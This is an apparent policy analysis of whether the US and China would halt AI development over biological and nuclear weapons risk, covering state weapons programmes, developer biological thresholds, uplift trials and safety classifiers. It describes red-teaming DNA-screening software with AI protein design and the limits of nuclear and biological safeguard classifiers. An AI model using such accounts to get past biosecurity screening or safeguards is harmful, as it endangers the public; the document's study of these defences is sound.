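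Claims about biodefense are mostly forecasts. The OPCW's advisers expect AI to speed up the slow search for medical countermeasures against chemical weapons. They base this on its use in ordinary drug research, and report that AI can shorten the early stages of developing a drug to two or three years in some cases. Clinical trials still take years, and developers of these treatments, like those of the smallpox drugs, usually have no patients to test them on.

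### The stakes for Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments both regard biotechnology as more than a medical matter. Beijing has counted it among China's strategic industries for more than a decade and published a five-year plan for the "bioeconomy" in 2022. In April 2025 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which the US Congress set up, warned that China was close to taking the lead and urged the government to make the field a national priority. The Belfer Center's report, which is not an official document, says competition with China makes American dominance "essential". It also warns that excessive regulation would slow American medicine and that weak regulation could permit a catastrophe.

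Trade in experimental drugs partly supports these warnings. Large Western companies now buy the rights to many medicines discovered in Chinese laboratories, but they bought few ten or fifteen years ago. Those deals cover drugs found by every method, and much of China's advantage comes from cheaper research and faster clinical trials, so the deals are stronger evidence that the two countries compete in medicine than that AI decides which one wins. The rentosertib trial, run in Chinese hospitals, is a more direct sign that China would have something to lose from a limit on AI drug design.

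L, the loss to a country that stops while its rival continues, should be smaller for medicines than for weapons. An American with lung disease can take a drug designed in China, and American companies can license it. The country would still lose profit, skilled jobs and some control over supply. Governments learned to worry about supply during the pandemic, when several countries restricted exports of vaccines and protective equipment. A government that expects similar restrictions in the next emergency will set L well above the commercial loss.

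### Would a narrow restriction spare medicine?

Instead of halting training, developers could remove a dangerous ability, or governments could forbid anyone to build it into a model. Either approach would leave the rest of AI medicine alone. The loss to medicine would depend on which treatments need the ability.

Many uses of AI in biology and medicine do not need the capabilities that would help someone build a weapon. BenevolentAI found its COVID treatment by searching known drugs, which did not require designing a poison. The phage designers succeeded without data on human viruses. Most work on cancer or lung disease needs a model that can recognise a toxic drug, but not one that can invent a chemical weapon.

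Vaccines are a mixed case. During the pandemic, scientists used AI models of proteins to predict which mutations would help the virus escape people's immunity, so that vaccine makers could prepare. An attacker would want the same prediction. But *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also describes a project that used AI to stabilise a protein from a bird flu virus, which can make the protein more useful in a vaccine. The scientists on that project needed data about a dangerous virus, but they didn't need to know what would make it worse. A rule against predicting immune escape would stop only the first project, while a rule against training on human viruses could stop both.

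Some defensive work requires the dangerous ability itself. Designing an antidote to an unfamiliar poison requires some idea of what the poison does to the body. Researchers also used AI protein-design tools to test the screening software used by companies that sell synthetic DNA, and found that it missed some redesigned versions of harmful proteins. They disclosed the weakness responsibly, and revised software detected many more of these versions. If every developer had removed this ability from its models, the companies might have learned of the weakness later, perhaps from an attacker who had trained his own model.

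Those who think restrictions would spare most medical research can argue that the danger is concentrated in a few tools. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a survey that found 1,107 biological AI tools in 76 countries and examined 57 of the most advanced. According to Bengio and colleagues, 23 percent of the best-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and more than 60 percent of those were fully open for anyone to copy. That is about 13 tools, eight of them open. Governments could restrict those 13 without touching the other thousand or so. Some developers already limit access themselves. Google DeepMind, for example, lets only selected researchers use AlphaProteo, its model for designing proteins that attach to chosen targets.

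The chief difficulty is defining the dozen. The review proposes risk levels for different kinds of biological AI, but a tool's level depends on the circumstances. Protein design is rated a moderate risk by itself and a greater one if the user can also order synthetic DNA. A treaty that restricts tools by name would therefore miss some dangerous combinations and restrict some harmless uses. Genome models are also hard to safeguard in practice. They work with sequences and cannot judge a user's intent, so a developer cannot train them to refuse harmful requests the way it can train a chatbot.

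James Lewis, a former American diplomat, doubts that negotiators could write a workable limit on AI yet. In an essay for the Center for European Policy Analysis, he argues that missile exporters can agree on limits because range and payload are easy to state in numbers, while AI has no equivalent measures that would last. He concludes that calls for an agreement on AI are premature and that governments should amend the existing treaties.

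Lewis's objection is convincing for toxicity prediction. A model that recognises mildly harmful drugs but misses deadly ones would endanger its honest users. Some medicines for the nervous system also act on the same processes as chemical weapons, so there may be no point on the toxicity scale that separates medicines from weapons. The objection is less convincing for viruses that infect people, because the developers of Evo 2 chose a boundary that other scientists can understand and check, even if it hinders vaccine researchers somewhat.

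The payoff model shows when removing an ability is better than restricting who can use it. Let D be the part of V that depends on the dangerous ability. A state that removes the ability from all models loses D, while a state that vets users keeps the whole of V and accepts more leaks. If removal eliminates a share n of the terrorist danger R, and vetting a share s, removal is better when

(n − s)R > D.

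With the invented values R = 10, V = 4 and s = 0.7, D is 1 if only a quarter of the medical benefit needs the ability, and removal is better if it eliminates more than 80 percent of the danger. If nobody can separate the ability from the rest of medicine, D is 4, and removal would have to eliminate more than 110 percent of the danger, which is impossible. A government that agrees with Lewis about the technology therefore has a reason to vet users, as it does with smallpox virus, and leave the models intact.

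Governments have done little of either. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 biological AI tools, of which only 3 percent had any safeguards. Most existing precautions, such as withholding a method, leaving out data or selecting users, have come from developers. A state that wants to be able to restrict access to a model has to act before the developer publishes its weights.

A treaty that halted only the largest training runs would leave many of these tools untouched. The 2022 model ran on one company's server, and developers commonly need only days and a few chips to train the specialised models that propose drug molecules. Drug companies would keep much of what AI now does for them, and anyone who wanted to could still repeat the 2022 experiment.

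Exempting specialised tools from a halt would reduce the harm to medical research, but perhaps not for long. General-purpose models have begun to do specialised design work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that Anthropic's Claude designed new proteins on its own, and that they attached to their targets in laboratory tests. As drug companies come to rely on general-purpose models, the exemption will protect a smaller share of their research.

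## What state weapons programs could gain from AI

Weapons scientists can use the same AI models as drug companies. If a major power still has people working on biological weapons, whatever AI adds to their work is part of V, the state's own benefit from the capability, and gives that government a reason to cheat on a halt. The Biological Weapons Convention bans such work and no government admits to it, so most public claims about current programmes come from rival governments.

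### American findings on four countries

Each year the US State Department assesses how well other countries keep their arms control commitments. The latest available edition (US State Department, 2025) covers 2024 and makes findings on four countries under the BWC. Article I of the treaty bans biological weapons, and Article II requires members to destroy what they had or convert it to peaceful use.

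| Country | Finding on an offensive programme | Finding on the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | The US "assesses" that Russia maintains one | In violation of Articles I and II |
| North Korea | The US "assesses" that North Korea has one | In violation of Articles I and II |
| Iran | The US "continues to assess" that Iran has not abandoned its intention to develop agents for offensive purposes | Activities "continue to raise concerns" about Article I |
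| China | The US "assesses" that China had one from the 1950s to at least the late 1980s, and makes no finding of a current one | Earlier activities raise "concerns" about Article I; not enough information to judge Article II |

When American officials "assess" something, they are judging from intelligence that may be incomplete or wrong. Their statements that activities "raise concerns" are weaker than accusations.

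The department believes that Russia absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it, and can now produce and deploy agents for a range of military objectives. Its public evidence is much weaker than that conclusion. It cites an expensive renovation of a military institute at Sergiyev Posad, near Moscow, where Soviet scientists once developed viruses as weapons. It also objects that Russia reports "nothing new to declare" in its annual declarations to other BWC members and never mentions the military laboratories. A government might renovate a virology institute, and hide the work, for defensive reasons. American officials had questioned Russian compliance since the 1990s, but did not state outright until April 2021 that Russia maintained an offensive programme, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, an article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs.

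The department is just as firm about North Korea. It thinks the country has had some biological weapons capability since at least the 1960s and that its scientists can genetically engineer organisms. It says only that North Korea is "probably" capable of making weapons suited to covert attacks. The country has submitted one annual declaration, in 1990, which reported nothing.

Iran's case is less clear. The department believes Iran could redirect legitimate research to producing lethal agents if its leaders asked for them, but does not know whether they have ordered anyone to keep that option open. It also admits that it has difficulty telling some of Iran's permitted medical and defensive work from work that would break the treaty.

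China joined the BWC in 1984. If the American dates are right, it broke the treaty for at least a few years afterwards, and it has never declared the old programme. The current concern is toxin research at military medical institutions, including work on marine toxins, which China leaves out of its declarations. The formal finding refers to the worrying activities in the past tense ("previously engaged"), but the analysis below it describes such research in 2024.

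The department raises AI in its section on China, writing that China "probably is capable of using publicly available artificial intelligence and machine learning" tools to advance work with potential weapons applications. This is a judgment about ability. The Washington Times (2025) went well beyond it, reporting that the Chinese military "is using artificial intelligence as part of the effort". Almost any country with a good university could use public tools, so the department's statement is poor evidence that AI has helped a Chinese weapons programme, or that such a programme exists.

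The accused governments reject the charges. Maria Zakharova, the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman, called the 2021 edition "information noise" that lacked conclusive evidence, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. China has long said that it never developed biological weapons. North Korea's state news agency said in 2017 that the country opposed developing or possessing them. Iran, whose soldiers suffered Iraqi chemical attacks in the 1980s, also denies seeking biological weapons.

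Russia makes accusations of its own. In 2022 it became the first country to bring a complaint to the Security Council under the BWC, over American-funded laboratories in Ukraine. Only China voted with Russia, while the United States, Britain and France voted against and ten members abstained. UN disarmament officials said they knew of no weapons programme in Ukraine, and the United States says it paid for disease surveillance and for securing Soviet-era collections. In June 2026, American intelligence officials declassified documents on more than 120 foreign laboratories with American funding. *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind* (2026), an opinion article from the Russian International Affairs Council, cites the documents as further grounds for suspicion.

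Americans have criticised the compliance reports too. *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*, from the Federation of American Scientists, complained that the 2020 edition offered little evidence. Intelligence agencies also have a poor record of assessing biological weapons programmes. During the Second World War the Allies overestimated Germany's programme and had almost no idea of the extent of Japan's. Late in the Cold War, American analysts grossly underestimated the Soviet programme. Cross and Carus, in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (2025), report that a former head of the US National Intelligence Council called this the worst American intelligence failure of the Cold War.

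The errors have gone in both directions, so a reader can't correct for them by assuming that the department exaggerates. Of the two findings that matter most for a halt, the one on Russia is more credible, because the Soviet programme certainly existed and its military laboratories are still closed to outsiders. The department has much less evidence to show on China, the rival whose consent a halt most needs, and it claims much less.

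### Would AI make biological weapons more useful?

Most armies have no biological weapons and show no sign of wanting them. Sandbrink suggested in 2023 that AI might change this by making the weapons more predictable. The former diplomat James Lewis disagrees in his CEPA essay, which describes biological weapons as easy to make but hard to use because they may infect the attacker. He accepts that AI makes it easier to design more sophisticated weapons, but he does not think it removes the difficulties of using them or the reasons not to.

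Lewis supports this with history, but he mistakes two chemical weapons cases for biological ones. He writes that nobody has used a biological weapon except in a salad bar and a subway car. The salad bar is a genuine case. In 1984 followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated food in Oregon restaurants and made 751 people ill. The subway is presumably Tokyo's, where Aum Shinrikyo used sarin, a chemical weapon. Lewis also describes the American bombing of a medicine factory in Sudan as a mistake about biological weapons, but the Clinton administration destroyed that factory in 1998 because it suspected a link to nerve gas.

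Lewis's omissions matter more. He leaves out the 2001 anthrax letters and Japan, whose army deliberately spread plague, cholera and other diseases in China during its invasion. Cross and Carus call Japan's attacks the only large-scale use of biological weapons, and they also mention smaller cases, such as the Rhodesian and South African use of biological agents against guerrillas.

Japan's experience does support Lewis on the danger to the attacker. In 1942 Japanese troops entered an area their own side had contaminated, and many fell ill. A prisoner later told American interrogators that more than 1,700 had died. The Japanese army still continued its attacks for years, but against a country that had few doctors and could not retaliate with the same kind of weapon. A government that attacked a rival with nuclear weapons and good hospitals would risk much more and gain less.

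Sandbrink and Lewis partly discuss different obstacles. AI design tools might help a weapons scientist predict how an agent will behave in the body. They would help less with other sources of unpredictability, such as where an epidemic will have spread three months after an attack, and they would not stop the victim from retaliating. A commander would also want proof that the predictions were right. Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, whom Cross and Carus quote, regard the move from computer to physical testing as a major bottleneck. Large military tests are also among the few parts of a secret programme that satellites might detect.

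Cross and Carus, two American specialists on past biological weapons programmes, ask more broadly whether advances in biology cause arms races. In a qualitative review, they compare known state programmes since 1900, look for the reasons governments started and ended them, and compare those reasons with theories of how arms races work.

They count only about two dozen programmes. At most ten ran at once, in the late 1970s, and today's total would be historically low even with Iran and China included. Most programmes employed fewer than 100 people and never produced an effective weapon. Since the Second World War, most have belonged to intelligence and security services, which wanted to assassinate opponents. Only the United States and the Soviet Union are known to have been able to spread agents on a large scale, and there is little evidence that even the Soviet military had a plan for using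 them in battle.

The reasons for starting a biological weapons programme are often obscure. In many cases where records survive, an influential scientist persuaded the government that germs could become weapons, with only a vague idea of how an army would use them. Fear of an enemy contributed in some cases. But Cross and Carus think that in the United States, poor intelligence about German germ warfare served to justify a programme that scientific advisers already wanted.

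They conclude that an arms race is highly unlikely, mainly because the weapons have so little military use. They give this more weight than moral revulsion, since states readily agree to give up weapons they consider useless. Nixon's 1969 decision to renounce biological weapons fits that explanation. They also argue that past arms races involved weapons a rival could see and compare, such as battleships, bombers and missiles. States can't count a rival's biological weapons this way, because large programmes tend to keep few finished weapons and rely on factories that could produce them when needed. A secret arsenal also can't deter an enemy, because the enemy doesn't know it exists.

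Cross and Carus reject what they call technological determinism, the belief that a technology will drive governments to adopt a weapon whatever their politics or military needs. They point out that biology has advanced enormously without a corresponding rise in the number of state weapons programmes.

That evidence is weaker than it looks. Cross and Carus say that intelligence agencies are largely incapable of detecting a small covert programme, so the count of known programmes may be low partly because some have gone undetected. The Soviet Union was an anomaly by number, as they say, but it was also a superpower, and the new genetics helped persuade its leaders to expand their programme. An agreement to halt AI would depend on a few great powers, so one great power that expanded its programme matters more than twenty small states that lost interest.

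They could best reply that people have predicted a biological arms race since the 1970s and only one country behaved as predicted. On present evidence, they and Lewis are probably right that AI has not yet made biological weapons attractive to most armies. The possibility Sandbrink raises could still come true with design tools that do not exist yet.

The objections that put off generals hardly apply to covert killing, because a security service needs very little of a poison and has no epidemic to control. Cross and Carus expect most future state use to be covert killing, sabotage, and attacks on crops or livestock. Giordano (2026), in *Breaking (Bad) Biotech*, notes a recent example, the use of epibatidine, a poison found in South American frogs, which European governments reported at the Munich Security Conference. They had concluded that it killed Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition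 leader who died in prison in 2024. Russia denies killing him. For the few governments that murder their opponents this way, V is above zero, but probably far below what they expect from AI in medicine or industry.

### Fear of a rival's lead

A government may worry that its rival wants biological weapons even if it doesn't want them itself. Nathan Paxton, who works on biological policy at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, developed this point in the organization's *Trump-Xi Summit* on the day of Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in September 2026. He argues that perceptions of AI may drive the danger of biological weapons more than AI's actual abilities do.

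Paxton begins with a problem familiar from the BWC, which is that a country's intent is hard to infer from dual-use work. Leaders have to guess, and the political scientist Robert Jervis found that they generally assume the worst and let suspicion in one area affect their judgment in others. In Washington, politicians and company leaders speak openly of keeping America's lead in AI and excluding China from the gains. Some of them also say that AI might end humanity. Chinese leaders who hear both claims may see their exclusion as a threat, whatever the Americans promise, and may reconsider whether the United States wants biological weapons.

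Political scientists call this a security dilemma. One country's effort to protect itself frightens another, which responds in kind and frightens the first. Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage over defence and when preparations for the two are hard to tell apart. Dual-use AI clearly meets the second condition. Lewis would deny that it meets the first, since a biological attack may also harm the attacker, but an already suspicious government may not be reassured by that.

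The dilemma could lead a state to seek the capability even if it does not want the weapon. Suppose Chinese officials consider biological weapons useless but believe that American models can now design agents that existing vaccines would not stop. They would want equally good models to find out what such agents might be and prepare countermeasures. They might also want to be able to build a weapon quickly if the Americans did. They could pursue both aims without having decided to build a weapon. The American finding on Iran describes a similar position, in which a government may use lawful research to preserve the option of building a weapon.

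Defensive research using AI that could design dangerous agents would look much like a weapons programme to a rival state. According to the Russian International Affairs Council article, Russia interprets the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) as banning research that adds up to an offensive capability, even if its sponsors call it defensive. Under that interpretation, an American model that could design dangerous agents would itself be evidence of a violation. The United States applies a looser standard to its own work, as it did in 2001 when it defended its copy of a germ bomb.

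Cross and Carus doubt that security dilemmas explain past biological programmes. They note that Russia has spent a decade accusing the United States of running secret weapons laboratories, with no sign that any country has started a programme in response. This is a fair objection to the idea that suspicion leads states to build weapons, but it is less relevant to whether suspicion makes them seek models, computing power and skilled biologists, which governments want for other reasons and can acquire without breaking the BWC.

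If Chinese leaders fear falling behind, they see L, the loss to a state that stops while its rival continues, as well above zero, even if neither country intends to make a weapon. A halt that both sides trusted would ease this fear, since neither could pull further ahead. But it would also preserve the existing gap, so the country that was behind would have to accept staying behind.

Restricted access has a related weakness that the payoff model leaves out. When an American company reserves its strongest biological models for vetted American and allied users, terrorists lose access, but so do Chinese scientists, and Paxton expects that kind of exclusion to alarm Beijing. Sharing defensive results, such as vaccines or warnings of a newly discovered weakness in DNA screening, might reduce the alarm without handing over the models. It would not help much if Chinese officials assumed that the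 Americans were holding back the most important results.

### Nuclear weapons and the weapons laboratories

The argument for a halt covers both nuclear and biological weapons, but the United States and China may legally build nuclear ones. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises both countries as nuclear-weapon states and does not forbid them to have an arsenal, although it obliges them to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. A nuclear weapons laboratory can therefore openly buy an AI model for weapons research, while a biological weapons laboratory would have to hide its purpose by claiming to work on vaccines.

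Nuclear programmes are also easier to recognise than biological ones. Cross and Carus compare Taiwan's secret twentieth-century nuclear programme with its alleged biological one. Historians know a good deal about the nuclear programme and almost nothing about the biological one.

The main obstacle to a terrorist nuclear weapon is getting fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosion. Making it takes large industrial plants that only states have built, so a terrorist group would have to steal or buy it. Aum Shinrikyo bought a sheep station in Australia partly to look for uranium, but never came close to building a bomb. A chatbot cannot supply the material, though it might help someone plan a theft or find a smuggler.

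Designing a nuclear weapon has long been a smaller obstacle than obtaining the fissile material for it. In 1964 the Livermore laboratory in California asked a few young physicists with no access to nuclear secrets to design a weapon from published sources. Within three years they had a design that the laboratory judged credible. But even skilled designers cannot build a weapon without fissile material, so AI advice on nuclear design would add less to the terrorist danger than advice on biology, where attackers may be able to grow what they need.

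For nuclear weapons, a halt could probably remove only a small part of R, the expected loss from terrorism, while V may be large. If V is greater than R, the condition s > 1 − V/R holds even when s is zero, and a state would rather keep the capability without restrictions than give it up. In practice, restrictions on what the public can ask barely hinder a weapons laboratory, so a government can have both the capability and the restrictions.

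On 30 January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos in New Mexico, for use by scientists there and at the Livermore and Sandia laboratories. These three laboratories design and maintain America's nuclear weapons. OpenAI listed several civilian uses, including research on disease and energy, as well as nuclear security work, which it described as reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials and weapons. It promised to review the nuclear security uses selectively, with advice from employees who hold security clearances. Los Alamos later moved Venado to a classified network.

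In July 2025 Livermore expanded its use of Anthropic's Claude to as many as 10,000 staff. That November Trump ordered the Energy Department, which owns the laboratories, to build a national AI platform for science, called the Genesis Mission. The department's stated aims for the mission include systems to keep the nuclear stockpile safe and reliable.

Little is publicly known about what the models have contributed to the weapons themselves. They probably help most with routine work. The United States stopped explosive testing in 1992 and has since relied on laboratory experiments and computer simulation to judge whether ageing warheads still work. Scientists doing this write a lot of code and search decades of old reports, and a general-purpose model can help with both without any secret information about bombs. A training halt triggered by any dangerous ability would deprive the laboratories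 of better programming assistants.

China is even less open about its laboratories, but it also appears to value advanced computing for weapons research. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops the country's nuclear weapons, had bought advanced American chips at least a dozen times in two and a half years, despite a 1997 ban on sales to it. These purchases were of hardware and predate the current models, so they show only that the academy would go to some trouble to get computing power.

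The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the US Energy Department that maintains the nuclear arsenal, also helps keep nuclear knowledge from the public. In 2024 it began testing Anthropic's models to see whether they might reveal dangerous information. The two organisations then built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into worrying and harmless ones. The aim is to answer students who ask how a reactor works without helping people who are trying to build a weapon.

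The agency could not give Anthropic classified information, and Anthropic did not want to hand over its customers' conversations. So the agency supplied a list of warning signs that it could share, and Anthropic used the list to generate several hundred artificial conversations to train and test the classifier. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that the classifier had caught about 95 percent of the dangerous test questions and flagged none of the harmless ones. The company had already begun using it on some of its real traffic.

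Those results are encouraging but limited. A test with a few hundred examples cannot rule out a false alarm rate of around 1 percent, and real conversations are messier than artificial ones. Anthropic found that news about the Middle East produced extra false alarms because many people asked innocent questions about nuclear weapons. Suppose 100 of ten million conversations are dangerous, and the classifier catches 95 of them but wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand. It would also flag about 10,000 harmless conversations, and somebody would have to separate the dangerous ones from the rest.

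Government users are under looser rules. In June 2025 Anthropic introduced models for American national security agencies that refuse less often when handling classified material. Anthropic also works with the government to keep its models from helping the public with nuclear weapons.

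## Frontier models that crossed their developers' biological thresholds

Since May 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have treated several of their models as possibly able to help a beginner make a biological weapon. Both companies had defined this ability in advance and tied precautions to it, so their thresholds worked much like a trigger in a treaty. They blocked dangerous requests and limited some versions to vetted users, but continued to train stronger models despite the biological risk.

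### The thresholds

Anthropic acted first, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not determined whether the model was dangerous enough to need stronger protections, but it applied them anyway so that it could test and improve them before they became necessary. It designed these protections, called AI Safety Level 3, against skilled non-state attackers. Classifiers check requests and answers in real time and block help with long sequences of weapons work. They are not meant to block single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of sarin.

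Anthropic also introduced more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. One limits how fast data can leave the company's computers. The weights are large files, so stealing them would take a long time and staff would have a better chance of noticing.

OpenAI made a similar decision that July about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that carries out tasks on a computer. A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it could "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but as a precaution it treated the model as High and turned on the safeguards for that level. It gave GPT-5 the same rating for the same reason.

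Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 defines the two thresholds the company was using for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, obtain and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. This is close to Karnofsky's first tripwire. The second, CB-2, concerns new weapons. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need, at every stage from designing an agent to spreading it.

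| Date | Model | Developer's finding | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Undecided; stronger protections as a precaution | The public, with safeguards |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Treated as "High" as a precaution | The public, with safeguards |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Treated as CB-1; below CB-2 | Vetted partners; the public got Fable 5, the same model with more safeguards |
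| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Treated as CB-1; below CB-2 | The public, with safeguards |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Treated as CB-1; below CB-2 | Vetted users; the public got Fable 5.1 |

The companies chose the word "treated" carefully. Anthropic still finds it hard to say with full confidence whether any model passes CB-1, but it acts as if its strongest models do. It has extended this policy to less powerful models, giving Claude Sonnet 5.5, from its mid-priced line, the same biological protections as Opus 5.

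In June Anthropic placed Mythos 5 near the CB-2 threshold and called its decision much less clear than for earlier models. It thought the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on new biological weapons and materially increase their chances of success. But the model seldom produced original ideas, recovered badly from its own mistakes, and followed plans in which it had already identified flaws. Anthropic concluded that the model could not yet replace most kinds of world-class expert.

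The result depended partly on how Anthropic had worded the threshold. An earlier version concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record of changes to company policies. The new version requires a model to replace the best specialists in the world, so a model that makes expert teams more likely to succeed can fall below it, though it would be hard to place below the old one. Anthropic describes the new wording as a clarification, although its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an "updated threshold" for novel weapons among the changes to its policy.

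A company can revise its own rules in this way, but two rival governments would have to agree on a rule's wording before anyone knew which models it would cover. Each would also be suspicious of any clarifications the other proposed later.

According to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it would postpone training its next generation of models from November 2026 to January 2027. He wanted time to better protect the model weights and improve the company's standards for alignment, which means getting a model to behave as its developers intend. He described the delay as precautionary and said that no security or safety incident had caused it. Better protection would make models with biological abilities harder to steal, but the delay was short, involved only one company, and was not a response to a biological threshold.

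Companies lose revenue when they stop training, so their choices are only indirect evidence of what a state would do. But governments had chances to object. Anthropic released Fable 5 after working for weeks with the American government and Britain's AI Security Institute to test its safeguards, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

### How much the models help

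The most direct test of whether language models help beginners is a randomised laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which closely resembles the test Karnofsky proposed. They gave about half of 153 novices access to mid-2025 language models, while the others had only the internet. All the novices attempted a series of harmless laboratory tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus.

Among participants with AI, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without it, or about four people versus five. Because these numbers are so small, a rough calculation suggests that the true effect of AI could be anything from cutting the completion rate by nearly four-fifths to almost tripling it.

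The individual tasks provide more data, since many people who did not finish the sequence succeeded at part of it. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with an uncertainty interval from 0.74 (about a quarter less likely) to 2.62. Modest gains on each task could compound over a whole project. If AI made each of three independent steps 1.4 times as likely to succeed, completing all three would be about 2.7 times as likely (1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4).

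The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists, but it cannot show what the models of late 2026 would do. A laboratory trial takes months to organise, run and analyse, and by then developers have released stronger models. If states in a treaty waited for this kind of proof, they would always be judging old models. But if they had acted on suspicion, as the companies did, they would have stopped training in May 2025 because of models that, on the best evidence now available, helped beginners only modestly if at all.

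Studies of newer models have mostly tested planning, which takes days instead of months. Anthropic's strongest evidence that Mythos 5 might be close to CB-2 came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists with doctorates, three of them specialists in plant disease, were each paired with someone skilled at using language models. Each team had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist did better than every team with one, on both scientific quality and feasibility. The expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

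With only six teams, two generalist teams would take the top two places one time in five by chance if specialists and generalists were equally good. Every team used the model, so nobody knows how large the gap between unaided specialists and generalists would have been on this task. The figure of 72.5 days is a guess by the graders.

Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos 5.1 with two specialist and three generalist teams. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, the specialists scored slightly higher this time because they noticed technical problems that the model had missed, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model.

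The two exercises suggest that current models can bring a trained biologist close to a specialist's level when writing a plan in an unfamiliar field. Nobody carried out the plans, so the exercises do not show that they would work. In a separate test of Mythos 5, five teams developed scenarios for a biological catastrophe, and after review, every plan still had at least one critical gap. The novices in Hong's trial, by contrast, had to get results in a laboratory. The better results on paper may therefore come from the newer models, the easier task or the participants' training, and the studies cannot separate these causes.

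Anthropic asked specialists in chemistry and biology to rate Mythos 5.1's help on a scale from 0 to 4. The biologists' median score was 2, which means the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in the expert's knowledge of neighbouring fields. Two chemists compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. No reviewer has yet given any of the company's models a 4, the score for help as good as a world-leading expert's.

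MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, points out that Anthropic's conclusion about CB-2 depends heavily on tests of this kind, which require a lot of skilled human work. The choice of reviewers can change the result, as the chemists' scores show. A rival government would hesitate to stop its own laboratories because of a few opinions that an American company had collected and paid for.

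The third kind of evidence comes from real use. On 10 September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the disclosure also covered cyberattacks and surveillance.

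These cases show that the company found people whose work worried it and could cut off their access. They cannot show how much the model helped, because there is no record of how the same people would have done without it. Intent is also hard to infer from a conversation, and a company can report only the misuse it detects.

The people in the September cases were scientists. This fits Anthropic's own tests, in which users with more expertise got more out of the model. Anthropic expects Mythos 5 to speed up the work of "even (or perhaps especially)" experts in biology. If so, a state with thousands of biologists would gain more from such a model than a terrorist group would. That would contradict the assumption, in the second step of the argument for a halt, that a government with experts has no use for the ability that makes the model dangerous.

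### What governments want from the same models

The crop exercise was Anthropic's best evidence of danger, but it also tested defence. If a model can produce a plan against an engineered disease in two days instead of three months, a government preparing to defend against an attack would want it.

American biodefense advisers have asked for exactly this kind of help. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a private panel led by former politicians and officials, has promoted an Apollo Program for Biodefense since 2021. Its update of July 2026 includes three purposes for which governments could use AI:

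- Surveillance means noticing an outbreak early. A model might pick out an unusual pattern in hospital records, wastewater samples and reports from other countries sooner than an analyst would.
- Medical countermeasures are vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests. AI could help choose what to develop and speed up the early research.
- Attribution means working out who made or released an agent. AI could compare its genome with known strains and look for signs of engineering.

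Attribution is especially valuable to a state that fears terrorists, because someone who expects to be caught may not attack. After the anthrax letters of 2001, investigators took years to identify a suspect. Better attribution would reduce R, the expected loss from terrorism, as well as add to V. A halt would give up this reduction along with the other benefits.

The commission can only make recommendations, and Congress and the government decide whether to fund them. A proposal for an AI system is also not evidence that the system would work. Some programmes with the same aims exist. The CDC began testing wastewater nationally in 2020 and samples from arriving air travellers in 2021. In 2018 IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research office, started a project to detect signs of genetic engineering in organisms. A Defense Department programme with the Livermore laboratory used AI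 and supercomputer simulations to redesign a COVID antibody that no longer worked well against new variants, and published the results in 2024.

All of these began before the models in the table existed, and relied on laboratory methods or specialised software. They show that the American government wants earlier warnings, quicker treatments and better attribution, and will pay for them. They are weaker evidence that it needs a general-purpose model above the CB-1 threshold to get them, since monitoring outbreaks, for example, does not require a model that can coach a beginner.

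Ordinary biologists already use general-purpose models. Anthropic cites Benchling, whose software helps researchers organise their data, and Biomni, a system that uses Claude to speed up the analysis of biological data and to design experiments. Anthropic is advertising its own product here, but scientists have also complained when the company blocked their requests, which suggests that they value the tool.

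### Vetted access for biologists

Anthropic released its June 2026 model in two forms. Anyone could use Fable 5, but its new classifiers blocked requests about advanced biology. When a classifier blocked a request, users of Anthropic's own apps automatically got an answer from an older, weaker model. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and went only to selected partners, at first mainly organisations that defend important software.

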